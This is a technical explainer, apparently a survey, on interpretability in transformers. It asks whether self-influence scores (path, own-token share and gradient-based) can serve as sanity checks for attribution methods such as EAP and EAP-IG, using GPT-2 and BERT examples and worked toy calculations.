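# Self-influence scores as a check on attribution methods in transformers

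## Attribution methods, circuits and what a sanity check can show

An attribution method scores each input token or internal part of a neural network by how much it contributed to a particular output. Interpretability researchers use these scores to pick out the few parts worth examining in a model that has thousands. But nobody has the right answers to check the scores against. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lists studies in which popular methods disagreed with one another, or produced scores that barely changed when the model was changed. Checks that take little compute would therefore be useful. One candidate is to measure self-influence, which is how strongly a token, or the part of the network that carries it, affects itself, and to track how that score changes from layer to layer.

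### The transformer as a graph

Most of the work discussed here uses GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It is a decoder-only transformer, which means that it takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At every token position the model keeps a vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, which starts as an embedding of the token plus an embedding of its position. Each of the twelve layers then adds to this vector twice:

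$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{Attn}^{l,h}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Here i is the position, l is the layer and h is one of the layer's twelve attention heads. An attention head takes a weighted average over positions, which moves information from one token to another. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into logits, one raw score per word in the vocabulary, and these become probabilities.

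The running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. No layer overwrites the stream, so a token's own embedding stays in the sum unless a later component adds a vector that cancels it.

The sum in the first equation runs only up to position i because the causal mask lets a head take information only from its own position and earlier ones. In a sentence that begins "When Mary and John", the vector at "Mary" can combine information only from "When" and "Mary", however many layers it passes through. The vector at the first position contains information only from its own token.

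Because the outputs of a transformer's components are added together, the model is easy to draw as a computational graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) treats attention heads and MLPs as nodes, with edges that carry one node's output to another. A node's input is the sum of the outputs of all nodes with an edge to it. GPT-2 small then has 158 nodes (144 heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the logits) and 32,491 edges. Counting three edges into each head from every earlier node, one each for its query, key and value, gives exactly this number of edges. A circuit is a subgraph from input to logits that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task.

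In a run, each node exists once per token position, so a sixteen-token sentence gives 2,528 copies of the 158 nodes, and only attention links different positions. Many automatic methods ignore this and give each edge one score for the whole sentence. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that scores can then cancel. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another sums to zero and drops to the bottom of the ranking. In GPT-2 small, the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between rankings with and without such cancellation, against 3.9% between rankings that differed only in the data sample. This matters for self-influence because it describes one token at one position, while the underlying circuit may come from scores combined across positions.

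### One sentence in two versions

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard test case, indirect object identification (IOI). The model receives a sentence such as "When Mary and John got to the office, John gave a letter to" and should continue with "Mary", the recipient. The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour by hand to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

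IOI is a toy task, but it is convenient because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is a hand-made circuit to compare with. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, kept it as one of four tasks, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it on GPT-2 small for much the same reasons.

To find out which edges matter, one needs a second sentence that differs in just the respect under study. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name:

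- Clean: "When Mary and John got to the office, John gave a letter to"
- Corrupted: "When Mary and John got to the office, Sally gave a letter to"

In the corrupted version neither "Mary" nor "John" repeats, and the model gives them about equal probability. Activation patching runs the model on both sentences and stores every node's output. It then runs the clean sentence again, but replaces the value on one chosen edge with the value from the corrupted run, recomputes everything downstream, and measures the logit difference. If the difference drops from 3.5 to 2.9, that edge contributed 0.6 to the model's preference for "Mary". An edge that handles only grammar should score close to zero, because the grammar is the same in both sentences. The choice of corrupted sentence therefore determines what the scores measure.

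Patching has the strength of actually intervening on the model, but it can miss parts that matter. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that start copying the right name only after the usual heads are removed, so removing one part may change the output little even when the model normally uses it. The more practical problem is compute, because every edge needs its own forward pass. For GPT-2 small, that means 32,491 passes per pair of sentences.

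### Scoring every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, treat the effect of a patch as if it were linear in the change to the activation. For an edge from node u to node v, with clean activation $z_u$ and corrupted activation $z'_u$, the score is

$$\text{EAP}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

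where $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss L with respect to v's input when the model runs on the clean sentence s. For IOI the loss is minus the logit difference. Suppose the activation has only two components and goes from (2, 1) to (0, 1), while the gradient is (−0.5, 3). The change is (−2, 0), the product is 1, and EAP predicts that patching this edge would raise the loss by 1. The second component has the steeper gradient but adds nothing, since it is the same in both runs. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply every number needed, for all edges together.

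On two of three tasks, EAP recovered the hand-made circuits better than the slower patching-based search it was meant to replace. Its estimates for individual edges were much less accurate. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, where real patching was feasible, Syed and colleagues found an R² of only 0.27 between estimated and measured effects, and the estimates tended to be about twice the measured values. A method can evidently rank edges usefully even when it gets the sizes of their effects wrong.

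The linear estimate fails where the loss is flat. Suppose the activation is a single number a and the loss is (a − 1)², with a = 1 in the clean run and a = 0 in the corrupted one. Patching raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the gradient at a = 1 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

EAP-IG, the variant that Hanna and colleagues introduced, borrows a remedy called integrated gradients. It takes the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean input and averages them:

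$$\text{EAP-IG}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{K}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

The z and z' inside the loss are the token embeddings of the whole clean and corrupted sentences. The formula has to blend embeddings because there is no sentence halfway between one with "John" and one with "Sally". With K = 1, the formula is the same as EAP. Hanna and colleagues chose K = 5, which in the toy example gives gradients of −1.6, −1.2, −0.8, −0.4 and 0. Their average is −0.8 and the score is 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

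The straight path only partly solves the problem. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that the gradient for an edge in the IOI task was almost zero over the first and last fifth of the path, so much of the average came from points that added little information. They instead used the model's gradients to shape the path, which improved faithfulness by up to 17.7% on individual datasets.

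EAP-IG-KL keeps the same formula but replaces the logit difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the loss. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here the next-token predictions of the altered model and those of the clean run. This loss does not require specifying a right and a wrong answer, and the score covers any shift in the prediction, including shifts unrelated to "Mary" or "John". Plain EAP cannot use it because the divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean run, so every gradient is zero and every edge scores zero. The blended inputs avoid this problem, although the last of the K points is the clean input itself and always contributes zero.

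These methods are still in use. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn a mask over the edges did best at locating circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) builds on EAP and a version of EAP-IG, which it takes to be the benchmark's two strongest attribution methods.

### From scores to a faithfulness figure

Scores become a circuit when one keeps the highest-ranked edges and discards the rest. Faithfulness then asks whether the kept part matches what the model actually computes. Hanna and colleagues test this by running the clean sentence with corrupted values on every edge outside the circuit. If m is the logit difference that survives, b the whole model's value on clean sentences and b' its value on corrupted ones, then

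$$\text{normalised faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

Suppose the whole model scores b = 3.6 on clean sentences and b' = 0.1 on corrupted ones, and a circuit of 500 edges scores m = 3.0. The circuit's faithfulness is (m - b') / (b - b') = 2.9 / 3.5, or about 0.83. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recover at least 85% of performance with 1–2% of the edges, which is roughly 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small. This circuit is small enough, but its score is just below the 3.075 needed to recover 85%.

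A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the corrupted run, and 1 means it matches the full model. Scores can also exceed 1. A circuit with m = 4.0 would score 1.11. This can easily happen in IOI because some heads reduce the model's preference for the correct name, so a circuit that omits them can score higher than the full model it is meant to describe. Mueller and colleagues argue that "faithfulness" has been used for two different goals, finding the parts that help performance and finding all the parts that affect it, and they measure the two separately. For the second goal, a score of 1.11 is an error of 0.11.

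On IOI, with logit difference as the loss, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from the gradient methods EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8. The KL loss did not show this shortfall. They also found that a circuit's overlap with a hand-made one is a poor guide to its faithfulness. EAP circuits share many nodes with hand-made ones, yet on a subject–verb agreement task EAP's circuit was completely unfaithful until it had 1,000 edges. Unlike the other methods, EAP had not given a high score to one essential edge, from the token embeddings to the first MLP.

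### What a check can prove

Faithfulness tests need an intervention and a well-chosen corrupted input. A sanity check is more modest and tests a single property that any acceptable method must have. The idea in this field goes back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which studied methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. An edge detector, which uses no information about the classifier, produces strikingly similar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues argued that one can reject a method for a given purpose if its output stays the same under a change that ought to matter for that purpose. Their argument gives no reason to trust a method just because its output does change.

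Passing a sanity check is necessary for an attribution method to be correct, but not necessarily sufficient. For example, the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting the first position, so a method is wrong if it attributes part of the model's representation at the first word, "When", to the later word "Mary". But a method that assigns random scores while respecting the mask would pass this check.

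Passing a check is stronger evidence that a method is faithful when fewer unfaithful methods pass. Suppose half the methods tested are faithful and all of those pass. If 90% of the unfaithful methods also pass, a pass raises the probability that a method is faithful from 50% to 53%. If only 10% do, it raises the probability to 91%. A failure counts against a method only if a faithful method could not have failed, and for many plausible-sounding checks, nobody has shown this.

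Self-influence must meet the same two requirements. Zhang, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits*, computed self-influence scores for each token, layer by layer, in GPT-2 circuits selected by EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-IG-KL, and interpreted the changes as steps in the model's reasoning. Using the scores to judge the attribution methods themselves also requires some value, or some pattern across layers, that a faithful method must produce and an unfaithful one often would not. It is an open question whether a token's influence on itself can provide one, and we can't pose that question properly until we define "influence on itself".

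## Choosing which self-influence to measure

"Influence on itself" can refer to at least three quantities. Path self-influence is the sum of the effects that travel from a node along the edges of the computational graph and back to the same node. Own-token share is the fraction of a position's representation at a given layer that comes from its own input token. Gradient self-influence is the product of a loss's gradient with itself, usually after a correction for how sharply the loss curves. The three can give unrelated values for the same token. Zhang and colleagues computed gradient self-influence in their GPT-2 study but interpreted it as a token's contribution to the model's decision, which is closer to what people usually want from own-token share.

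A toy model with two token positions shows the differences. Each position holds a single number instead of a vector, and both numbers start at 1. Each of two layers adds half of position 1's value to position 2, as an attention head might. Position 1 stays at 1 because the causal mask keeps position 2 from affecting it. Position 2 goes from 1 to 1.5 to 2. The model then multiplies this final value, h = 2, by a weight w = 1 to give an output of 2.

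### Along the paths of the graph

Edelman, Akyürek and Wang (2023), in *Backpropagation through Back Substitution with a Backslash*, treat differentiation as a problem about paths in a graph. The weight of an edge is the derivative of one node with respect to a node that feeds directly into it. The overall effect of one node on another is found by multiplying the weights along each path between them and adding the products.

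Call position 1's value a, and call position 2's value b₀ at the start, b₁ after the first layer and b₂ after the second. Position 1 feeds into b₁ and b₂ with weight ½ each. The residual stream carries b₀ into b₁ and b₁ into b₂ with weight 1. With the nodes in the order a, b₀, b₁, b₂, and each row holding the edges that leave one node, the edge weights and total influences are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I-A)^{-1} = I + A + A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & \tfrac12 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

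The top right entry is the total influence of a on b₂. It is 1 because a direct path contributes ½ and the path through b₁ contributes another ½.

Every diagonal entry of the second matrix is also 1, whatever the weights. The matrix A holds paths with one edge, A² holds paths with two, and so on. Edges only run from earlier nodes to later ones, so no path returns to its start, and all these powers have zeros on the diagonal. The ones come from the identity matrix I, which represents the path with no edges, since the derivative of anything with respect to itself is 1. In a real transformer the nodes hold vectors, so each entry is a matrix of derivatives and the diagonal holds identity matrices, but the argument is the same.

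The sum is also exact, because no path in the toy model has three edges and A³ is therefore zero. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (Boughammoura, 2026) proves the corresponding result for the backward pass of a feedforward network, where the series has at most as many terms as there are layers. A deviation from 1 therefore can't come from cutting off an infinite series.

Generating text does not create a cycle either, although the model takes its own output as input. Each generated word becomes a new position in the next input and cannot affect earlier positions. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces how prompt tokens affect a later word through the words generated in between, using a graph whose edges always point from earlier tokens to later ones.

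Some programs return 0 on the diagonal instead of 1. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Anthropic that draws a graph of the interpretable features active on a single prompt. To decide which nodes to keep, the method computes (I − A)⁻¹ − I, which leaves out the path with no edges. Walker and Ewetz compute A(I − A)⁻¹, which is the same matrix. Anyone comparing scores from two programs needs to know whether each one returns 0 or 1 on the diagonal.

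Any other value indicates a bug. Suppose a programmer gives each position one node for the whole network instead of one per layer. The residual connection from b₀ to b₁ then becomes a loop from position 2 to itself. A loop with weight s puts 1/(1 − s) on the diagonal, so a weight of 0.5 gives a "self-influence" of 2. With the toy model's weight of 1, the inverse doesn't exist. Two nodes that feed each other with weights 0.5 and 0.4 would each score 1.25. If the weights of such loops differed between layers, the scores would vary with depth, and someone could easily mistake that variation for a property of the model.

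A correct diagonal is not evidence that the attribution method is faithful, because random edge weights also produce one if the edges point forward. EAP scores would too, but putting them in A makes little sense because they estimate changes in the loss, so multiplying two of them along a path does not give an influence.

The off-diagonal entries depend on the weights and can be wrong, so they are worth testing. Ameisen and colleagues tested them by switching off features one at a time and measuring the effect on downstream features. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between the influence computed from the graph and the measured effect was 0.72.

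### How much of a position is still its own

In the toy model, position 2 starts out entirely as its own token. After the first layer its value is 1.5, of which 1 is its own, so its own-token share is 67%. After the second layer the value is 2 and the share is 50%. The share falls because the layers add material from position 1, while the token's own part stays at 1. Position 1 receives nothing from other positions, so its share stays at 100%.

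This score compares position 2 at one layer with position 2 at an earlier layer. Those are different nodes, so the score is not on the diagonal of the influence matrix. It also differs from the off-diagonal entry from b₀ to b₂. That entry is 1, because a small increase in b₀ raises b₂ by the same amount, while the score is 50%.

Getting the share from the graph requires multiplying each derivative by the value of its source node and dividing this contribution by the receiving node's total input. Two thirds of b₁ then comes from b₀, and three quarters of b₂ comes from b₁, which supplies 1.5 of b₂'s total of 2. The path from b₀ to b₂ has weight 2/3 × 3/4 = 50%.

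Attention rollout is a popular shortcut for this calculation. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use it in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* to find which parts of an image a vision encoder attends to. They average the attention weights of selected heads in each layer, add the identity matrix for the residual connection, rescale each row to sum to 1, and multiply the layers together. If we treat the toy model's ½ as an attention weight, rollout gives position 2 an own share of 2/3 in each layer. Its cumulative own share is then 67% after the first layer, which is right, and 44% after the second, which is too low. The error arises because rollout gives the residual stream the same weight in both layers, although position 2 had grown from 1 to 1.5 before the second layer added to it.

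So own-token share can expose an error in an attribution method, at least where the correct share can be worked out. This is harder for a real transformer, because the contributions are vectors and can partly cancel. If a token contributes 3 in some direction and the other tokens contribute −1, the sum is 2. Dividing the token's contribution by the sum gives a share of 150%, while dividing it by the combined size of the contributions gives 75%. Any measured share depends on this kind of choice, except at the first position, where the causal mask rules out other tokens.

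Even an exact share would not show how the model uses the representation. A position's representation might come 90% from its own token while the later layers use only the other 10%. EAP scores estimate the effect on the output, so they can be right whether the share is high or low.

### The gradient multiplied with itself

Gradient self-influence needs a loss, and therefore a target for the output. For the toy model, we use the squared loss ½(wh − t)², where t is the target. The gradient with respect to the weight is g = (wh − t)h, and the Hessian, a single number here, is H = h² = 4.

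If the target is 2, the model's output is exactly right. The gradient is zero, and so is g²/H. If the target is 5, the gradient is −6 and the score is 36/4 = 9. Nothing inside the model differs between the two cases. The output is still 2, position 2 is still half its own token, and every edge has the same weight. The algebra shows why the score changes anyway:

$$\frac{g^2}{H} = \frac{(wh - t)^2 h^2}{h^2} = (wh - t)^2$$

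The activation h cancels, and what remains is the squared error. A token can supply the whole of a correct answer and score zero.

The plain form, g·g, leaves out the Hessian. Like g²/H, it is 0 when the target is 2, but when the target is 5 it is 36 instead of 9. Since h does not cancel, g·g grows with the size of the activation. If h were 4 and the target 7, the error would still be 3 and g²/H would still be 9, but g·g would rise from 36 to 144.

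The inverse-Hessian form makes more sense in the setting it came from. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, wanted to know what would happen to a trained model if one of its training examples had counted for slightly more. Suppose the parameters minimise the average loss over n examples. If example z gets a small extra weight ε, the parameters that minimise the new loss differ from the old ones by about −εH⁻¹g(z), where H is the Hessian of the average loss. The loss on another example z′ then changes by about

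$$-\epsilon \; g(z')^\top H^{-1} g(z)$$

Removing z from the training set is the same as setting ε to −1/n. When z′ and z are the same example, the formula predicts that the loss on z would rise by gᵀH⁻¹g/n if the model had never trained on it. A high score therefore means that the model would do much worse on the example without having trained on it.

Here H is an average over all the training data, so it no longer cancels as neatly as in the toy model. Koh and Liang describe its inverse as a measure of the "resistance" of the other examples. With a single parameter, a gradient of 3 gives a score of 9 if the curvature is 1, but 900 if it is 0.01. Low curvature means that the parameter can move without raising the loss on other examples much. The highest scores therefore go to examples with a large error that the rest of the data barely constrains.

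Giving an example more weight lowers its own loss, so Koh and Liang's influence of an example on itself, −gᵀH⁻¹g, is never positive when H is positive definite. Zhang and colleagues also keep the minus sign. Anyone who sorts these scores from highest to lowest without first dropping the sign will find the most influential examples at the bottom of the list.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which avoids the Hessian by following the training process. It credits an example with the change in loss at each training step that used it. For a small step of size η on example z, the loss on z′ falls by approximately η g(z′)·g(z). When z and z′ are the same example, this is η g·g. In the toy model with a target of 5 and a step size of 0.01, the formula gives a drop of 0.36. The step moves w from 1 to 1.06, and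 the actual drop is about 0.35, from 4.5 to 4.15. Replaying every step of a long training run is impractical, so Garima and colleagues add up the products at saved checkpoints.

*Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2023) simplified this further to g·g at a single state of the model. Because g·g is a sum of squares over all the parameters, the scores of the separate layers add up exactly to the score of the whole model. Thakkar and colleagues used this to save compute by scoring text with only the first encoder layer and the first decoder layer. With the inverse Hessian, the layer scores don't generally add up to the whole model's score, because a change in one layer can alter the gradient in another.

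Both forms concern training. Zhang and colleagues, who use the inverse-Hessian form, describe a token's score first as its impact on the parameter updates and then as how much the token contributes to the decision. Moving from the first description to the second needs an argument, because no parameters change while the model completes a sentence. In the toy model, the two quantities clearly differ, because the score depends on a target that the model never receives as input.

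Changing the loss does not obviously help. The logit difference used for IOI has no target value to overshoot or undershoot, and its closest equivalent in the toy model is a loss of −wh. The gradient of this loss is −2 for any target, so g·g is 4 and no longer measures error. But the second derivative H is zero, so g²/H is undefined.

### What a high score means in training data

Researchers first used gradient self-influence to find bad training examples, treating a high score as a warning sign. Koh and Liang tried this on a spam filter trained on 4,147 emails, after flipping the labels of a random 10% of them. They then simulated a person checking the emails and correcting the wrong labels. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first uncovered the flipped labels sooner than starting with the highest training loss, and much sooner than checking at random. Self-influence evidently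 contained useful information that training loss alone did not.

Garima and colleagues explained that a mislabelled example should have high self-influence because it is an outlier. Little else in the data trains the model to give that label, so most of the drop in the example's loss has to come from the example itself. They changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, and ranked the images by self-influence. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for both influence functions and an older method called representer points.

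The timing of the measurement mattered too. The model eventually fitted 99.6% of its training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, and well-fitted examples have small gradients. Garima and colleagues also found more mislabelled deer and frogs when they used a checkpoint from early in training, and more mislabelled trucks when they used a later one.

The scores can be useful even when no errors have been planted. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) ranked the original images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and judged 16 of the top 20 to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous. These included some digits labelled 3 that looked more like badly written 8s.

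Thakkar and colleagues applied the idea to the unlabelled text used to train language models. Using the multilingual model mT5, they scored 10,000 samples each in English, Hindi and Bengali, then scored the same samples with the words in random order. The jumbled text had much higher self-influence on average in all three languages. English text from an unfamiliar domain also scored much higher on average, although such text is not necessarily bad.

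On TyDi QA, a test of question answering in many languages, a model trained on unfiltered text scored 49.1. Training a new model without the samples that had the highest self-influence raised the score to 51.6, while removing the samples with the lowest self-influence lowered it to 47.9.

Even so, high-scoring text was not always worth removing. Early in training, a large gradient often comes from something the model has yet to learn, so a high score can indicate informative text, while later in training it can indicate text that is probably noise. Thakkar and colleagues therefore also tried a schedule that gave high-scoring text more weight at first and less later, and this improved results as well.

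How to read a self-influence score depends on how it is defined. *InfCLIP* (2026), a study of data for models that match images with captions, defines a self score by an example's influence on other training examples, not on its own loss. Low scores, rather than high ones, then point to noisy pairs, because a mismatched image and caption have little in common with neighbouring examples.

Finding wrong labels has also become a standard way to compare attribution methods, though only those that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. *f-INE* (2025) mislabelled 20% of MNIST and found that its own method did about as well as TracIn. It beat influence functions by 3.8% on average and TRAK, another training-data method, by 13.9%. This test works because researchers know which labels they changed, and therefore which examples a good method should rank highly. They have no such list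 for the tokens of an IOI sentence. "Mary" is not an error for the score to find, and a faithful circuit could give it a high or low gradient self-influence depending on how well the model predicts the answer. None of the quantities in the table below provides a known value for checking the edge scores of EAP or EAP-IG.

| Quantity | What a large value means | Which attribution methods it can test |
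|---|---|---|
| Path self-influence, the diagonal of (I − A)⁻¹ | Always 1, or 0 if the program subtracts the identity. Anything else means a cycle in the graph or a bug in the code | Any method that adds up influence along paths, but only for coding errors |
| Own-token share | Most of the position's representation still comes from its own input token | Methods that trace representations back to input tokens, such as attention rollout |
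| Gradient self-influence with the inverse Hessian, gᵀH⁻¹g | The model has a large error on the example, and the other data do little to resist fitting it | Training-data methods such as influence functions, on data with known wrong labels |
| Plain gradient self-influence, g·g | The loss gradient is large, because of a large error, large activations or both | Training-data methods such as TracIn, on data with known wrong labels |

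## Measuring how much of a token's representation is still its own

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure own-token share in real transformers. These methods give estimates ranging from 3% to 81% for the same layer of the same model.

Most of this work uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT-base has twelve layers and 768 numbers per position, like GPT-2 small, but it is an encoder trained to fill in masked words. It has no causal mask, so every position can take information from every other.

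### Sensitivity to the input

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, introduced Hidden Token Attribution. It differentiates a position's representation with respect to the input embedding of each token in the text. Each derivative is a matrix, and its norm is a single number that measures how far a small change in that token would move the representation. Dividing by the sum over all tokens turns these numbers into shares:

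$$c_{ij}^{l} = \frac{\left\| \partial x_i^{l} / \partial x_j^{0} \right\|}{\sum_k \left\| \partial x_i^{l} / \partial x_k^{0} \right\|}$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the representation of position i after layer l, and $x_j^0$ is the input embedding of token j. The own-token share is $c_{ii}^l$. The derivative accounts for every component below layer l, including the MLPs.

Brunner and colleagues applied this to BERT on 408 texts with an average of 58 tokens. The median own-token share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The last figure is still about six times what a token would have if all 58 contributed equally. In the first three layers, a position's own token always contributed the most. By layer six, another token contributed more in 18% of cases, rising to 30% in the last two layers.

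The shares also depend on sentence length and word type. They were slightly larger on a dataset whose sentences average 11 tokens, because the total is split among fewer tokens. By the last layer, nouns and verbs had kept more of their own input than determiners and prepositions had. A difference between two tokens' layer profiles may therefore come from either factor.

A token can still be identifiable from its representation when its own share is low. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from BERT's last layer to the input embeddings, then looked for the nearest token in the same text. This identified 93% of tokens correctly, although the median own-token share at that layer was 10.7%.

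Hidden Token Attribution ignores the size of the input. Suppose a position's value is the sum of 1 from its own token and 3 from another. Its own token supplies 25% of the total, but both derivatives are 1, so the method returns 50%. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *GlobEnc* by multiplying each derivative by the corresponding input vector. The calculation took them about two hours for 256 short texts, while all the other methods they compared took five seconds in total.

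*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) applied Hidden Token Attribution to single attention heads, measuring both the contribution of the original input tokens and the contribution of the vectors that enter the head's layer. These differ because after the first layer every incoming vector is already a mixture of tokens. The remaining methods score one layer at a time, so getting an own-token share from them requires multiplying the layers' score matrices together.

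### Splitting a layer into contributions

A layer's attention step can also be taken apart without derivatives. In BERT, this step adds the heads' outputs to the incoming vector and then applies layer normalisation, which rescales the result. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, showed that the output is exactly a sum of one vector per position, plus a constant. The vector that position j contributes to position i is

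$$T_i(x_j) = g\Big(\sum_h \alpha_{ij}^h f^h(x_j)\Big) \;\text{ for } j \neq i, \qquad T_i(x_i) = g\Big(\sum_h \alpha_{ii}^h f^h(x_i) + x_i\Big)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}^h$ is the attention weight in head h, $f^h$ applies that head's value and output matrices, and g is the part of layer normalisation that acts on each contribution separately. The extra $x_i$ on the right is the residual connection. Kobayashi and colleagues compare the length of the position's own vector with the length of everything that comes from elsewhere:

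$$s_i = \frac{\| T_i(x_i) \|}{\| T_i(x_i) \| + \big\| \sum_{j \neq i} T_i(x_j) \big\|}$$

On Wikipedia text, this share averaged 81% per layer in BERT-base, far above the 30.6% that Brunner and colleagues found after the first layer with Hidden Token Attribution. Part of the gap may arise because the 81% is an average over layers, and Kobayashi and colleagues found more mixing in the early ones. The formulas also differ, because Hidden Token Attribution adds up the lengths of the other tokens' vectors, while Kobayashi and colleagues add up the vectors first and then take the length of the sum. Suppose a position's own vector has length 4, and 100 other tokens each contribute a vector of length 0.1, all at right angles to one another. Adding up the lengths gives 10, so the position's own share is 4/14, or 29%. Adding up the vectors first gives a length of only 1, so the share is 4/5, or 80%.

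A high share in each layer can still leave little at the end. A position that keeps 81% in each of twelve layers ends up with about 8% of its original material, not counting material that moves to other positions and later returns.

The decomposition leaves out the MLP. It also takes the attention weights as given, although each token helps to determine them.

ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) starts from the same vectors but scores them by their distance from the layer's output. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, had two reasons for this. Length ignores direction, so a long vector scores highly even if it points away from the output. And a few components of BERT's vectors are so large that they dominate the usual Euclidean length. ALTI therefore uses the Manhattan norm, which adds up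 absolute values without squaring them. With $y_i$ as the output of the attention step,

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_k)\|_1\big)}$$

In the earlier example of contributions of 3 and −1, the token's own vector is at distance 1 from the output of 2, so it scores 2 − 1 = 1. The other contribution is at distance 3, so it scores zero. The token's own share is therefore 100% under ALTI, whereas comparing lengths gives 75%.

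Multiplying the matrices of all layers, $C^l C^{l-1} \cdots C^1$, gives each input token's share of each position. Ferrando and colleagues tested these shares by deleting the tokens that each method ranked highest and measuring how far BERT's confidence in its original answer fell. On film reviews the average fall was 0.317 for ALTI, compared with 0.223 for the best gradient method. Much of ALTI's advantage came from scoring by distance. With Euclidean distance it reached 0.300, but with length instead of distance it reached only 0.134. Like the method it builds on, ALTI leaves out the MLP. It also leaves out the classifier on top of the model, so it can't show which answer a token supports.

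Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), does include the MLP. It sets token j's value vector to zero in every head, leaves all the attention weights as they were, and recomputes the layer's output at position i. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(x_i^{\neg j},\, x_i\big)$$

Value Zeroing leaves out what the residual connection carries, because it zeroes only the value vectors. If no head at position i attends to position i, then $C_{ii}$ is zero, even though the residual connection passes the position's whole incoming vector through to the output. This suits the method's purpose of measuring how a position uses its context, but the diagonal of C does not measure how much of a token's representation is still its own.

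### Using the diagonal to test a method

Each of these methods produces a matrix with one row and one column per token position. The diagonal contains each position's self-influence score. These scores can vary, unlike the diagonal of (I − A)⁻¹ for the whole graph, so they can expose an error in the method.

Many studies have simply read the attention weights as contributions. This leaves out the residual connection, and therefore most of what a position keeps. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to correct this. With A as the attention weights averaged over heads, rollout's matrix for each layer is ½I + ½A, so the residual connection always gets half the weight. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) puts both approaches in one formula, here with λ as the weight on attention:

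$$\tilde{A} = (1 - \lambda) I + \lambda A$$

Raw attention sets λ to 1, and rollout sets it to ½. The fixed ½ leaves out the effect of the value and output matrices, which can make the attention output much smaller or larger than the vector it is added to. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the hidden states change.

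Kobayashi and colleagues compared five ways of measuring how much a position mixes in from its context. Subtracting their averages from 100% gives the share that the position keeps in a single layer:

| Method | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| Attention with vector lengths | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| Attention weights with a fixed half for the residual | 51.4% | 52.1% |
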